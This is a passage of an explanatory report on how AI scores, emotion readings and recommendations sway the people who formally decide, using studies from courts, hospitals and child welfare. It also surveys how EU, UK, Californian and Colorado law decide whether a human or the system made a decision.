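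Of those offered a colleague, 68.3% accepted, compared with 63.2% of those offered the AI. With groups of this size, the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 18 points in the colleague's favour to 8 points in the AI's, though Leyer and colleagues describe the rate as higher for the human. People's feelings about the two helpers differed much more clearly. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their attachment to the colleague at 3.47 and to the AI at 2.60. They also rated the AI's offer as more intrusive (2.91 vs 2.02). Twelve people commented that the helper might not be capable of the task, and all twelve had been offered the AI.

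So most people accepted a machine that they didn't much like and that some of them doubted, much as the Greek teachers kept the marks of a grader they would rather not have had. But nobody in this experiment saw an emotion reading or risked losing a real client. Delegating also differs from taking advice, because a presenter who reads the board herself can compare her impression with the AI's, while one who delegates gives the AI's readings a weight of 1 before seeing any of them.

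## How an output that only prepares a decision comes to settle it

A presenter who lets an AI system read the board for her knows she has handed over the task, but an organisation can hand over a decision without noticing when it lets software sort, score or label the cases that a person then formally decides. The law may treat such preparation more leniently than the decision itself, but the preparation can still settle a case in several ways, each leaving different traces. Most of the evidence comes from courts, hospitals and child protection, and little of it concerns emotion readings.

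### Which cases a person sees

Suppose a health advice line receives 1,000 calls in a week, 50 of them from people in distress. Software scores every call for distress and passes the top 100 to a nurse, who decides whom to call back. If 30 of the 50 distressed callers are among those 100, even a nurse who never makes a mistake will miss the other 20.

Her records would look excellent, because every decision she makes is correct and she rejects 70 of the 100 calls, so nobody could accuse her of rubber-stamping the software's choices. She never made a decision about the 20 missed callers, so they appear as neither overrides nor agreements, and the software's reading has a weight of 1 in their cases.

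The share of distressed callers who get help is the share the software passes on times the share the nurse recognises. If she recognises 80% of those she hears, the process finds 48% of distressed callers (0.6 × 0.8), or 24 people. If she recognised all of them, it would find only six more. The limit of 100 may simply be the number of calls one nurse can hear in a week, but whoever set it helped to decide what happens to the other callers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts, call the choice of such a threshold normative, because lowering it brings more false alarms and raising it brings more misses.

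They also describe the selective label problem. Courts can find out whether a defendant reoffends only if a judge releases them, so nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done. Similarly, nobody finds out how the other 900 callers to the advice line felt. A strict cut-off makes this gap especially hard to fill, because judges release some high-risk defendants but the nurse never hears a low-scoring call. If the company later retrains the software on her decisions, the training data will leave out the callers it missed. And if it mostly misses people who go quiet when they are distressed, the nurse may come to believe that quiet people are seldom distressed.

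A process has this problem if most of its cases have no human judgement on record. To find out how much harm it does, someone has to listen to a random sample of the calls that the software didn't pass on. If 20 of 900 such calls came from distressed callers, a sample of 90 would include two of them on average but would have about a 12% chance of including none, so a single sample with none is only mildly reassuring.

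### A number to start from

A person who sees every case may still start from the software's score. Two experiments tested this with COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. In the first, 225 online workers read profiles of 40 real defendants and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. A third of the workers saw no score, a third saw the COMPAS score, and a third saw the score with a warning about possible bias against minorities. The three groups were right 54.2%, 51.0% and 53.5% of the time, and the differences were not significant. COMPAS itself was right 65.0% of the time, so the workers who saw its score seem to have made little use of it.

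The second experiment used the same defendants, but the researchers lowered each score by three points for one group of workers and raised it by three for the other, staying within the 0-to-10 scale. The workers' own risk ratings averaged 3.88 with the low scores and 5.96 with the high ones. The two versions of a score were at most six points apart, so the pull was at least 0.35 of the gap, about as strong as that of the prosecutor's demand on judges. The researchers' own measure of the pull, averaged over the defendants, was 0.57.

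The two results are compatible because accuracy can stay the same while individual judgements change, as with the handler who judged 70 calls correctly both with and without her panel. A company that checks only whether accuracy changed after it installed a panel could wrongly conclude that its staff ignore the readings.

The workers may have been deferring to COMPAS rather than anchoring on its scores, and some deference was reasonable, since the real scores were better than their own predictions. Either way, they gave the same defendant a higher or lower rating depending on a score that the researchers had altered.

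Judges in real courts seem harder to influence than online workers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. In the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time when they had one, but their false positive and false negative rates for reoffending did not differ significantly from those in the control group. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign of over-reliance in this research. This is good reason not to assume that judges behave like online workers, although here too, similar error rates can hide changes in individual cases.

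A starting point can also be useful. In *Debias Human Judgment with a Common Decision Bias*, Shu (2018) gave people predictions about job applicants to use as anchors, and their hiring judgements became more consistent and more accurate. More precise anchors influenced people more, and people with more experience of selecting staff were influenced less. A panel that shows "angry, 82%" may therefore influence a handler more than one that shows "probably angry", even if the system isn't accurate enough to justify the extra precision.

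A software update can reveal this kind of influence. If the new version scores all callers ten points angrier, and the handlers' own ratings then rise too even though the callers haven't changed, the handlers are basing their ratings partly on the software's score.

### What the reviewer looks for

A label can also lead to confirmation bias, which affects what evidence people search for and how they evaluate it. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* separates this effect from anchoring.

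Suppose software on a hospital ward labels a patient "agitated" and a nurse goes to check. He is pacing, clenching his fists and giving short answers, which fits the label but could also mean he is in pain. If agitation and pain are equally likely at first, and each sign appears independently in 80% of agitated patients and 70% of patients in pain, seeing all three raises the probability of agitation only from 50% to 60%. Asking whether anything hurts would tell her much more, but with "agitated" in mind, she may never think to ask. If 90% of patients in pain would say yes, compared with 10% of agitated ones, a yes would reduce the probability of agitation from 60% to about 14%.

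There is little direct evidence for this mechanism. *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making* cites research in which health professionals started from an AI system's diagnosis and then "work[ed] backward" to see whether other information matched it. This does check the diagnosis, but the professional asks whether it fits before considering alternatives. In *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making*, which observed students in simulations, confirmation bias occurred together with long, narrow testing of a single hypothesis. Neither source tested emotion labels. In Futami and colleagues' study, students who watched videos beside emotion scores rated the speakers' words and actions in line with the scores, but the statistical evidence was weak.

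A wrong label probably does the most harm when the evidence is ambiguous. In *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants answered, then saw a machine's suggestion and could change their answer. On the hardest pairs, a machine that was right only 5% of the time reduced their accuracy from 54% to 38%, while one that was right 95% of the time raised it from 58% to 65%. On easier pairs, the inaccurate machine reduced accuracy by only three points. People who worked on the hardest pairs also found the machines about equally useful, regardless of their accuracy.

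There were only 20 people in each condition, so the exact figures are uncertain. The experiment also can't show whether the suggestion changed what people saw in the faces or whether they simply deferred to it. But reading a stranger's feelings is usually more like judging a hard pair than an easy one.

If every observation in a nurse's notes supports the software's label of "agitated" and none could have contradicted it, she probably looked only for signs of agitation. Her notes can then mislead a colleague who has never seen the label.

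### A flag or a recommendation

The wording of an output can determine how much people follow it. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line about men in a mental health emergency. For each call, they chose between sending medical help and sending the police, and were told to send the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or Black, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

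One group had no AI advice. The others had advice from a language model that either treated the men alike or was much more likely to suggest calling the police for Black and Muslim men. The advice appeared either as a recommendation to call for police or medical help, or as a flag shown only when the model had marked the call for risk of violence.

People without advice showed no significant bias, though some might have appeared if the summaries had hinted at race or religion instead of stating it. When the recommendations were biased, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. For non-experts, the odds were 1.55 and 1.72 times as high. At an odds ratio of 1.54, someone who would call the police for 25% of white men would call for about 34% of Black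 men in the same situation. When people saw biased flags instead of recommendations, none of these differences was significant.

Adam and colleagues also estimated how much advice pointing to the police raised the odds that people called them:

| Advice | Clinicians (number) | Non-experts (number) |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased recommendation | 2.74 times (87) | 2.87 times (114) |
| Biased recommendation | 2.82 times (90) | 3.82 times (103) |
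| Unbiased flag | 1.57 times (80) | No significant effect (94) |
| Biased flag | No significant effect (79) | No significant effect (97) |

Clinical experience did not clearly protect people from the biased recommendations. The flags reduced the influence of both bad and good advice, and non-experts seem to have ignored them altogether. A flag may therefore protect people from a bad system partly by making them use any system less. Clinicians followed unbiased flags but not biased ones, which suggests they could partly tell them apart. Adam and colleagues think the clinicians may have noticed that the biased model suggested calling the police implausibly often.

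Among clinicians, biased recommendations raised the odds of calling the police more than biased flags did, and a rough comparison of the published confidence intervals suggests that chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The same comparison gives weaker evidence that flags reduce racial disparity. The clinicians' odds ratio for Black men was 1.54 with biased recommendations and 1.12 with biased flags, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

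A change in Kentucky law shows that recommendations can also matter in real decisions. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied judges who set bail by phone, often with a defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high) in front of them. From June 2011, the law recommended that they not require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The way risk was calculated didn't change, yet judges released these defendants without money bail about 50% more often. Part of the increase happened because the law also made judges consider the risk level, which they had previously done in about 80% of cases. Albright attributes a rise of 30% to 40% in borderline cases to the recommendation itself.

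The recommendation came from a state legislature, which has authority that a software vendor lacks. Still, a free-text remark that a caller "is frustrated and ought to speak to a supervisor" is also a recommendation, and a handler may be more likely to transfer the call after seeing it than after seeing only "frustrated". A call centre can test this by removing the advice and keeping the emotion reading. If transfers fall, the advice had its own effect.

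### Readiness to act

People may hold back from an unpleasant action until a machine suggests it. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) examines this with accusations of lying. The software had only written text and judged whether statements were true, not what the people making them felt. But the experiment shows how an output can affect what people are willing to do to someone else.

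Each of 2,040 participants read one statement about someone's weekend plans and judged whether it was true. They knew that half the statements were lies and earned £0.50 for a correct answer. The writer was guaranteed a bonus only if the participant didn't accuse them of lying. Without software, participants accused the writer in 19% of cases, far fewer than the half who were lying. When everyone saw the software's verdict, accusations rose to 30%.

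Another group could buy the verdict for £0.05, and 31% did. These buyers accused the writer in 85% of cases when the verdict was "lie" and in 6% when it was "truth". Among people who saw the verdict without asking for it, the figures were 40% and 13%. Buyers were not clearly more suspicious to begin with. People who asked for a verdict but didn't get one made accusations in 28% of cases, compared with 21% for people who hadn't asked, a difference that was not significant.

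The average for people who saw the verdict automatically probably combines two kinds of participant. If 30% of them behaved like the buyers and the other 70% ignored the software, the group as a whole would make accusations after about 40% of "lie" verdicts and 16% of "truth" verdicts, close to the real figures. Similarly, in a call centre where handlers must click to see a reading, those who click may be the ones who act on it.

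The experiment can't show whether the verdict changed what people believed or only made them more willing to accuse. The software was right 67% of the time, and 63% of its "lie" verdicts were correct, so following it was a good way to earn the bonus. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that people could also shift accountability to the software. But participants who said they would feel guiltier about a false accusation were no more likely to buy the verdict, while those who thought the software outperformed the average person were more likely to buy it.

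An organisation could separate belief from readiness to act by asking staff how sure they are as well as what they would do. Suppose handlers who are 60% sure that a caller is about to become abusive end the call when the panel shows "angry" but stay on the line when it is blank. The panel has made them more ready to act at the same level of confidence.

### The cost of disagreeing

Agreeing with an output usually takes one click, while disagreeing takes time and requires a reason. A handler who rejects 12 readings in a shift and spends two minutes explaining each rejection would need 24 minutes. Beck and colleagues found that a similar extra step led participants to correct fewer figures.

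A mistake can also have worse consequences for the person who made it if they went against a recommendation. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker who suffers an extra personal loss from such an error. In the model, this makes people respond too strongly to recommendations. The output changes their decision without changing what they believe about the case.

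Suppose again that a clinician should call any patient with more than a 10% chance of distress, because missing a distressed patient is ten times as much trouble for her as making a call. If the software has flagged the patient, a miss might be 30 times as much trouble, because an investigator would ask why she ignored the flag, so it is in her interest to call anyone above 3.3%. If the software has labelled the patient "calm", a miss might be only five times as much trouble, because she can blame the label, so she calls only those above 20%. She therefore calls a patient with a 15% chance of distress if there is no label, but not if the label is "calm", although her estimate of his risk is the same.

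Albright thinks the Kentucky recommendation worked this way, by protecting judges from blame if someone they released committed a crime. The results fit that explanation, but judges who overrode the recommendation had to give a reason, if only a few words over the phone, so convenience may also have contributed. Albright also quotes a school therapist on the opposite problem, ignoring a warning that someone is high risk: "and you're just going to let them go?"

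Studies of mock jurors suggest that such fears have some basis. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 participants considered radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had found it. According to Penn State, telling mock jurors how often the AI makes mistakes reduced the blame. A follow-up experiment, reported in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, suggests that radiologists who disagree with AI need to do extra work to reduce their risk of blame. When a radiologist missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged, 75% of jurors found fault if the radiologist had looked at the scan only once after the flag, compared with 53% if the radiologist had looked twice.

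Following a machine's advice protects people from blame more in some cases than in others. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to consider a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm, and to rate how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, Americans gave a doctor who followed it 5.45 and one who rejected it 4.74, though the doctor who rejected it also departed from standard care. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, doctors who accepted it and doctors who rejected it got similar ratings, as if the advice made up for departing from standard care. Averaged over both kinds of advice, accepting it raised ratings by about 0.4 points among Americans,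 0.5 among German physicians and 0.2 among other Germans.

Fear of blame may also fade with experience. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a study of chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service, some radiologists were wary of disagreeing with the software at first. They soon became comfortable overriding it, because they could also see the patient's history and earlier images.

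If people agree with an output in order to protect themselves, they should agree more often when they expect scrutiny, even when the evidence is the same. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' rate of misconduct hardly changed. A clinic could look for a similar jump in agreement in the weeks after a complaint or an inspection.

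### When the human stays in charge

A software error in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers an unusual chance to test whether people can resist a wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies workers on a child welfare hotline who decide which reports to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. Some scores were wrong because the software had miscalculated its inputs. The researchers later worked out the correct scores.

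The workers did use the tool. After its introduction, they still investigated about 45% of reports, but they chose more high-scoring and fewer low-scoring ones. They also noticed many scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The investigations suggest that they chose well, because social workers accepted families for services in more than half of the cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

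Workers were less good at catching scores that were too high. They needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate reports scored as highest risk, yet they left 34% of these uninvestigated, and 43% of those that the tool had put in this category by mistake. They still investigated the other 57% of the mistaken ones. Below the top range, they showed little sign of correcting scores that were too high.

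Several conditions probably helped. The tool didn't select the cases, so reports with low scores still reached workers, who investigated around 30% of those with the lowest displayed scores. Workers had the authority to disagree with the score, and they had the call itself and the original records, which were often correct even when the score was based on wrong data. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that workers had time to inspect the records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study was retrospective, so it can't show which of these conditions mattered most.

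Giving people the authority to override an output doesn't ensure better decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. Defendants and the public gained little from these judges' control over the outcome. Frequent overrides are a good sign only if, as in Allegheny, people override wrong outputs more often than right ones.

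Unlike the hotline workers, a call handler can't check an emotion reading against records, so she needs time to ask the caller and has to treat his answer as evidence. She also needs practice in judging callers unaided. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether workers who started after the tool's introduction would do as well as those who learned without it. In a call centre with high turnover, there may soon be few handlers who have ever judged a caller without the panel.

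## Deciding in law whether the human or the system decides

Suppose a company asks job applicants to record video answers. Software scores each applicant's enthusiasm from 0 to 100, based on face and voice, and a recruiter who sees the scores decides whom to invite. A landlord uses the same software on video calls with prospective tenants. A person formally makes the decision in both cases, but the company and the landlord have very different legal positions.

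### The European ban

The company can't lawfully use the tool in the European Union. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*. It applies even though the recruiter makes the final decision. It also protects applicants who don't work there yet, since the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices extend the ban to recruitment.

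The Act makes an exception for medical and safety reasons, but the 2025 guidelines interpret it narrowly. An employer can't rely on this exception to monitor stress or burnout among staff in general. Systems that detect a driver's drowsiness don't need the exception, because the Act treats pain and fatigue as physical states, not emotions.

Renaming an emotion score is unlikely to change how the law classifies the system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) defines "emotions" broadly, so a system that finds "an angry attitude" in someone's voice or face still counts as emotion recognition. Detecting an obvious expression does not count by itself. A broadcaster may therefore track how often its presenters smile, but software that turns those smiles into an enthusiasm score is inferring an emotion.

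Whether the ban covers a tool depends more on the type of data it uses than on what it is called. The Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes faces, voices, posture and typing rhythm. Unlike EU data protection law, the Act does not require that biometric data be capable of identifying anyone. Typed words are not biometric data, so the ban does not cover a tool that scores applicants' enthusiasm from what they type. It would cover the same tool if it scored how they press the keys. Transcripts of spoken answers are harder to classify, because the words are not biometric but the software had to process a voice to get them, and the draft's example covers only typed text.

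This distinction has little to do with how readings influence people. A language model's remark that an applicant "seems unenthusiastic" could sway a recruiter just as much if the model had read only a cover letter.

### High-risk uses

The landlord's tool is legal under the AI Act because renting out a flat is neither work nor education. Annex III of the Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use, so the tool's provider (the software company) and its deployer (the landlord) have to meet certain requirements.

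According to the European Commission, call-centre software that infers from customers' voices whether they are happy or angry is high-risk, even if the company wants the results only for statistics. This would cover the "angry, 82%" panel. If the same panel also analysed the handler's voice, that part would fall under the workplace ban. A smartwatch that reads its wearer's mood from heart rate is high-risk too, even when nobody else sees the result.

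If the company switched to typed text, its tool would still be high-risk, because Annex III separately covers recruitment, and the draft includes software that scores applicants' written answers to decide who gets an interview. Annex III has no entry for private letting, so a landlord would avoid the high-risk rules by scoring enthusiasm from emails instead of video calls. Text tools can still be high-risk in other settings. For example, a chatbot that assesses the urgency of messages to an emergency mental health service is high-risk because it performs triage.

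### What counts as preparatory

The landlord's supplier might argue that its score only prepares the landlord's decision. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system from the high-risk rules if it performs a "preparatory task" for an assessment. A score shown to a person who then makes the decision is preparatory in the sense this report has used so far, but the legal exception is much narrower.

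In its draft, the European Commission reads "preparatory" as covering tasks that come before the assessment itself, such as indexing, searching and linking files. The test is whether the system materially influences the decision, meaning that it affects the decision's substance and thereby its outcome. A system may give an official general information, such as the relevant legal provisions, without materially influencing the decision. If it evaluates the particular case or recommends what to do, the Commission treats its role as decisive. An enthusiasm score evaluates a particular person, so it does not count as preparatory.

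Another exception, for "narrow procedural tasks", would not help either, because under the draft it does not cover systems that score or rank material, or even those that sort it into "useful" and "less useful". Recruitment software may qualify for an exemption if it schedules interviews, checks a professional qualification against an official register or organises CVs in a searchable database, but not if it ranks candidates, even when recruiters can override it.

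The supplier has a second problem, because none of the exemptions apply to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their behaviour, interests or reliability. Scoring an identifiable person's enthusiasm almost certainly counts as profiling, so the tool would probably stay high-risk even if the final guidelines defined "preparatory" more broadly.

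A supplier can't avoid the rules by adding a human reviewer or splitting the software in two. In its draft, the European Commission writes that human involvement can't change what a system is for. It also treats two modules as one system if one measures smiles and the other turns the measurements into a ranking.

The draft's examples don't make the distinction very clear. Software that interprets wildfire risk to help decide where to station firefighters is exempt, partly because analysts and a commander will evaluate its output. Software that tells an emergency call-taker that a waiting call may be life-threatening is high-risk, although the call-taker still decides. The likely reason is that the second system evaluates an individual's call. But a tool that transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords falls outside the category altogether, even though a call-taker who sees "chest pain"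 highlighted may well stop listening for anything else.

Classification also depends on what the provider intends the system to do, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider classifies the system before selling it, and authorities can later check the classification and impose penalties. Nobody needs to measure how much weight users give the output, so the landlord's tool would be high-risk even if every landlord ignored its scores.

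The guidelines are not binding, as the European Commission acknowledges, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The consultation on them closed on 23 July 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a vendor's guide, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have published an adopted text by early December.

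### Dates, and what Article 14 requires

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the high-risk rules but not the existing bans or most of the transparency duties, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the dates as amended:

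| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is being used on them |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, including emotion recognition and recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

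The landlord therefore already has to tell applicants about the software, but the rules on human oversight won't apply until December 2027. Even then, the high-risk rules generally cover a system that was on the market before they took effect only if its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system, termed "automation bias" in the article. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

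Making overseers aware of automation bias is a modest aim. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire alarm did so even though they had been reminded beforehand what other signs to look for. Article 14 does not set a share of wrong outputs that overseers have to catch, so a provider could put a warning about automation bias on the landlord's screen and claim to have met that part of the duty, whether or not the warning changed any decisions.

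### When the score is itself the decision

Data protection law applies to software that uses any kind of personal data, so it also covers the landlord who scores emails. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. For a long time, organisations could argue that this rule did not apply if a person signed off on the decision.

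The Court of Justice weakened that argument on 7 December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the result to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency about the data behind her score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how it calculated scores but refused to say how it weighted the information. It argued that the lender had made the decision.

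The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It gave "decision" a broad meaning and relied on the German court's finding that too low a score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its method, and the lender usually couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the score was produced.

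A tenancy is a contract, so the same reasoning could apply to the supplier of the enthusiasm score. If landlords nearly always reject people with low scores, the supplier may be making automated decisions and would then need one of the three justifications. It could not defend itself by pointing out that each landlord reads the score before replying.

The judgment is less directly relevant if the landlord owns the software and calculates the scores, because no second organisation then holds the explanation without having a duty to give it. The legal question is then whether the landlord's own decision was based solely on automated processing. The Court did not settle how much human involvement takes a decision out of that category.

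A process can also be automated for some people and not for others. If the recruiter sees only the applicants with the highest scores, the cut-off is the decision for everyone else, as it was for the callers the advice-line nurse never heard.

### How much the person has to do

The UK, California and Colorado have each tried to define the human contribution more precisely. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, and the new rules have been in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. If it is not meaningful and the decision affects someone significantly, the organisation must inform that person and let them make representations,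 obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health data, but otherwise the UK now allows such decisions much more freely than the EU.

California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in important matters, including employment and housing. "Substantially replaces" means using the output to make a decision without human involvement, so heavy reliance on the output doesn't count if a person is involved. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

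California's employment discrimination rules, in force since October 2025, have a lower threshold. They cover systems that merely "facilitate" a human decision, and their examples include analysing applicants' facial expressions or voices in online interviews. If a recruiter reviews every case, an employer can fall outside the privacy rules but still be responsible for discrimination the tool causes.

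Colorado's 2024 AI law also went further than California's privacy rules. It applied to systems that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, meaning that the factor was generated by an AI system, helped make the decision and could change the outcome. Lawmakers postponed the law to 30 June 2026 to allow time to revise it, so a company should check the wording now in force before relying on this definition.

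The differences matter most for a recruiter who does real work but usually agrees with the software. The table applies each test to three ways of using the same score, assuming an outside supplier produces it. The UK and California columns show whether the person's involvement would keep the process outside the rules on automated decisions. The entries are interpretations of the wording, not court rulings, and they leave aside the EU ban.

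| What the recruiter does | SCHUFA: does she draw strongly on the score? | UK: is her involvement meaningful? | California privacy rules: is she involved? | Colorado's 2024 wording: is the score a substantial factor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invites the top 20 without watching any recordings | Yes | Almost certainly not | No | Yes |
| Watches every recording and can overrule the score, but nearly always follows it | Probably | Arguable | Probably | Yes |
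| Decides first, then sees the score and rarely changes her mind | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Probably, because it could still change the outcome |

The second recruiter may have strong automation bias in Jovchevski and colleagues' sense, because she has seen the contrary evidence and follows the score anyway. She would probably still count as involved under California's privacy rules, since she knows how to read the score, looks at other information and has the authority to disagree. The SCHUFA test is better at detecting her reliance on the score because it depends on how much the score influences her decision rather than on the steps she goes through.

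That test does not distinguish bias from justified trust. An applicant would have the same rights whether the recruiter drew strongly on a score that deserved a weight of 0.8 or on a worthless one. This makes sense if the purpose is to let people understand and challenge the system that largely determined the result, which they have an interest in doing even when the system is accurate.

### Whether oversight rules ask too much of people

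Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, argues that rules of this kind have a more basic flaw. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made by machines alone, some required that people be free to overrule the machine, and others required human involvement to be meaningful.

Green has two objections. First, the research shows that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. They follow wrong outputs, and when they overrule an algorithm they often make the result worse. Second, the policies do harm by making flawed systems seem acceptable. An agency can answer doubts about a tool's accuracy by pointing to the official who checks it. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame that official, and the people who bought and built the tool escape much of the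 responsibility.

The bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study support the first objection, but the child welfare workers in Allegheny County are evidence that it doesn't always hold. Those workers could check scores against records, though, and nobody can check a reading of a stranger's enthusiasm that way. Green's pessimism therefore seems more justified for emotion readings than for many other outputs.

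Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it does not leave everything to the overseer. Providers of high-risk systems must also manage risks, check the quality of their data and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, while deployers must train their staff and monitor the system in use. The Act bans the interview tool instead of asking recruiters to resist it. Under the European Commission's draft, adding a reviewer doesn't make a high-risk tool low-risk, which removes one of the incentives Green worries about.

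This reply works fairly well for the AI Act's classification rules, but less well for laws where any protection depends on whether a human is involved. Under the UK and Californian privacy rules, a company can avoid duties by adding a reviewer who meets the definition. If the reviewer can't recognise wrong scores, applicants lose rights without getting better decisions. The reply is also incomplete for Article 14, because a provider can give overseers every means of rejecting an output without showing that the outputs they reject are the mistaken ones.

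Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that any planned human oversight will work, before the public or its representatives review the plan. Green does not conclude that humans should be removed. For the landlord, this would mean testing whether people can tell accurate enthusiasm scores from inaccurate ones before anyone loses a flat because of them. The proposal concerns governments, and a small landlord could hardly run such a study, but the supplier could.

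### Proving that someone drew strongly on a score

The Court set no percentage for "draws strongly". The finding that low scores led to refusal in almost all cases was enough in SCHUFA, but the same kind of figure can be misleading in recruitment. If the company invites one applicant in twenty, it will reject 95% of applicants whatever the software does, so a 95% rejection rate among low scorers does not by itself show that the company draws strongly on the score. The score has hardly mattered if 94% of high scorers are rejected too, but a rate of 60% among them would be much stronger evidence that the company relies on it.

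Even a large difference in invitation rates between high and low scorers might arise because the recruiter independently agrees with the software. A sudden jump at a cut-off is harder to explain that way. Suppose the screen shows scores of 60 and above in green. If the recruiter invites 12% of applicants who score 58 or 59 and 55% of those who score 60 or 61, the two groups are probably too alike for her own impressions to account for the gap. This shows a strong influence only near the cut-off, but many disputes will arise there.

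Hiding the score for a random share of applicants, or comparing decisions before and after a software update, can provide evidence across the whole range of scores. A claimant can't run such tests, and few companies will have run them before a dispute begins.

Ordinary records may be enough to settle the clearest cases. If 200 applicants each recorded three minutes of answers, watching them all takes ten hours. If a log shows that the recruiter processed all 200 in 40 minutes, she can't have watched most of them. Instructions to staff, automatic cut-offs, targets for decisions per hour and a requirement to explain every disagreement with the score would also help show how the company expected people to use it. Long viewing times are weaker evidence that the recruiter made the decision herself, because she can watch a whole recording looking only for signs that the score is right.

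Proving that a score changed one person's outcome is different from proving that a recruiter generally relies on the scores. Suppose the recruiter invites anyone she rates at 60 or above and gives the software's score a weight of 0.3 in her final rating. She would have rated one applicant 62, but the software's score is 40, so her final rating is 55.4 and she rejects him. The score changed the outcome, though few people would call a weight of 0.3 strong reliance. For another applicant, whom she would have rated 90, the same score of 40 lowers the rating to 75, and she still invites him. A claimant who shows only that the score changed his own outcome may therefore fail the SCHUFA test, while someone whom the recruiter would have rejected anyway may pass it because she usually follows the software.

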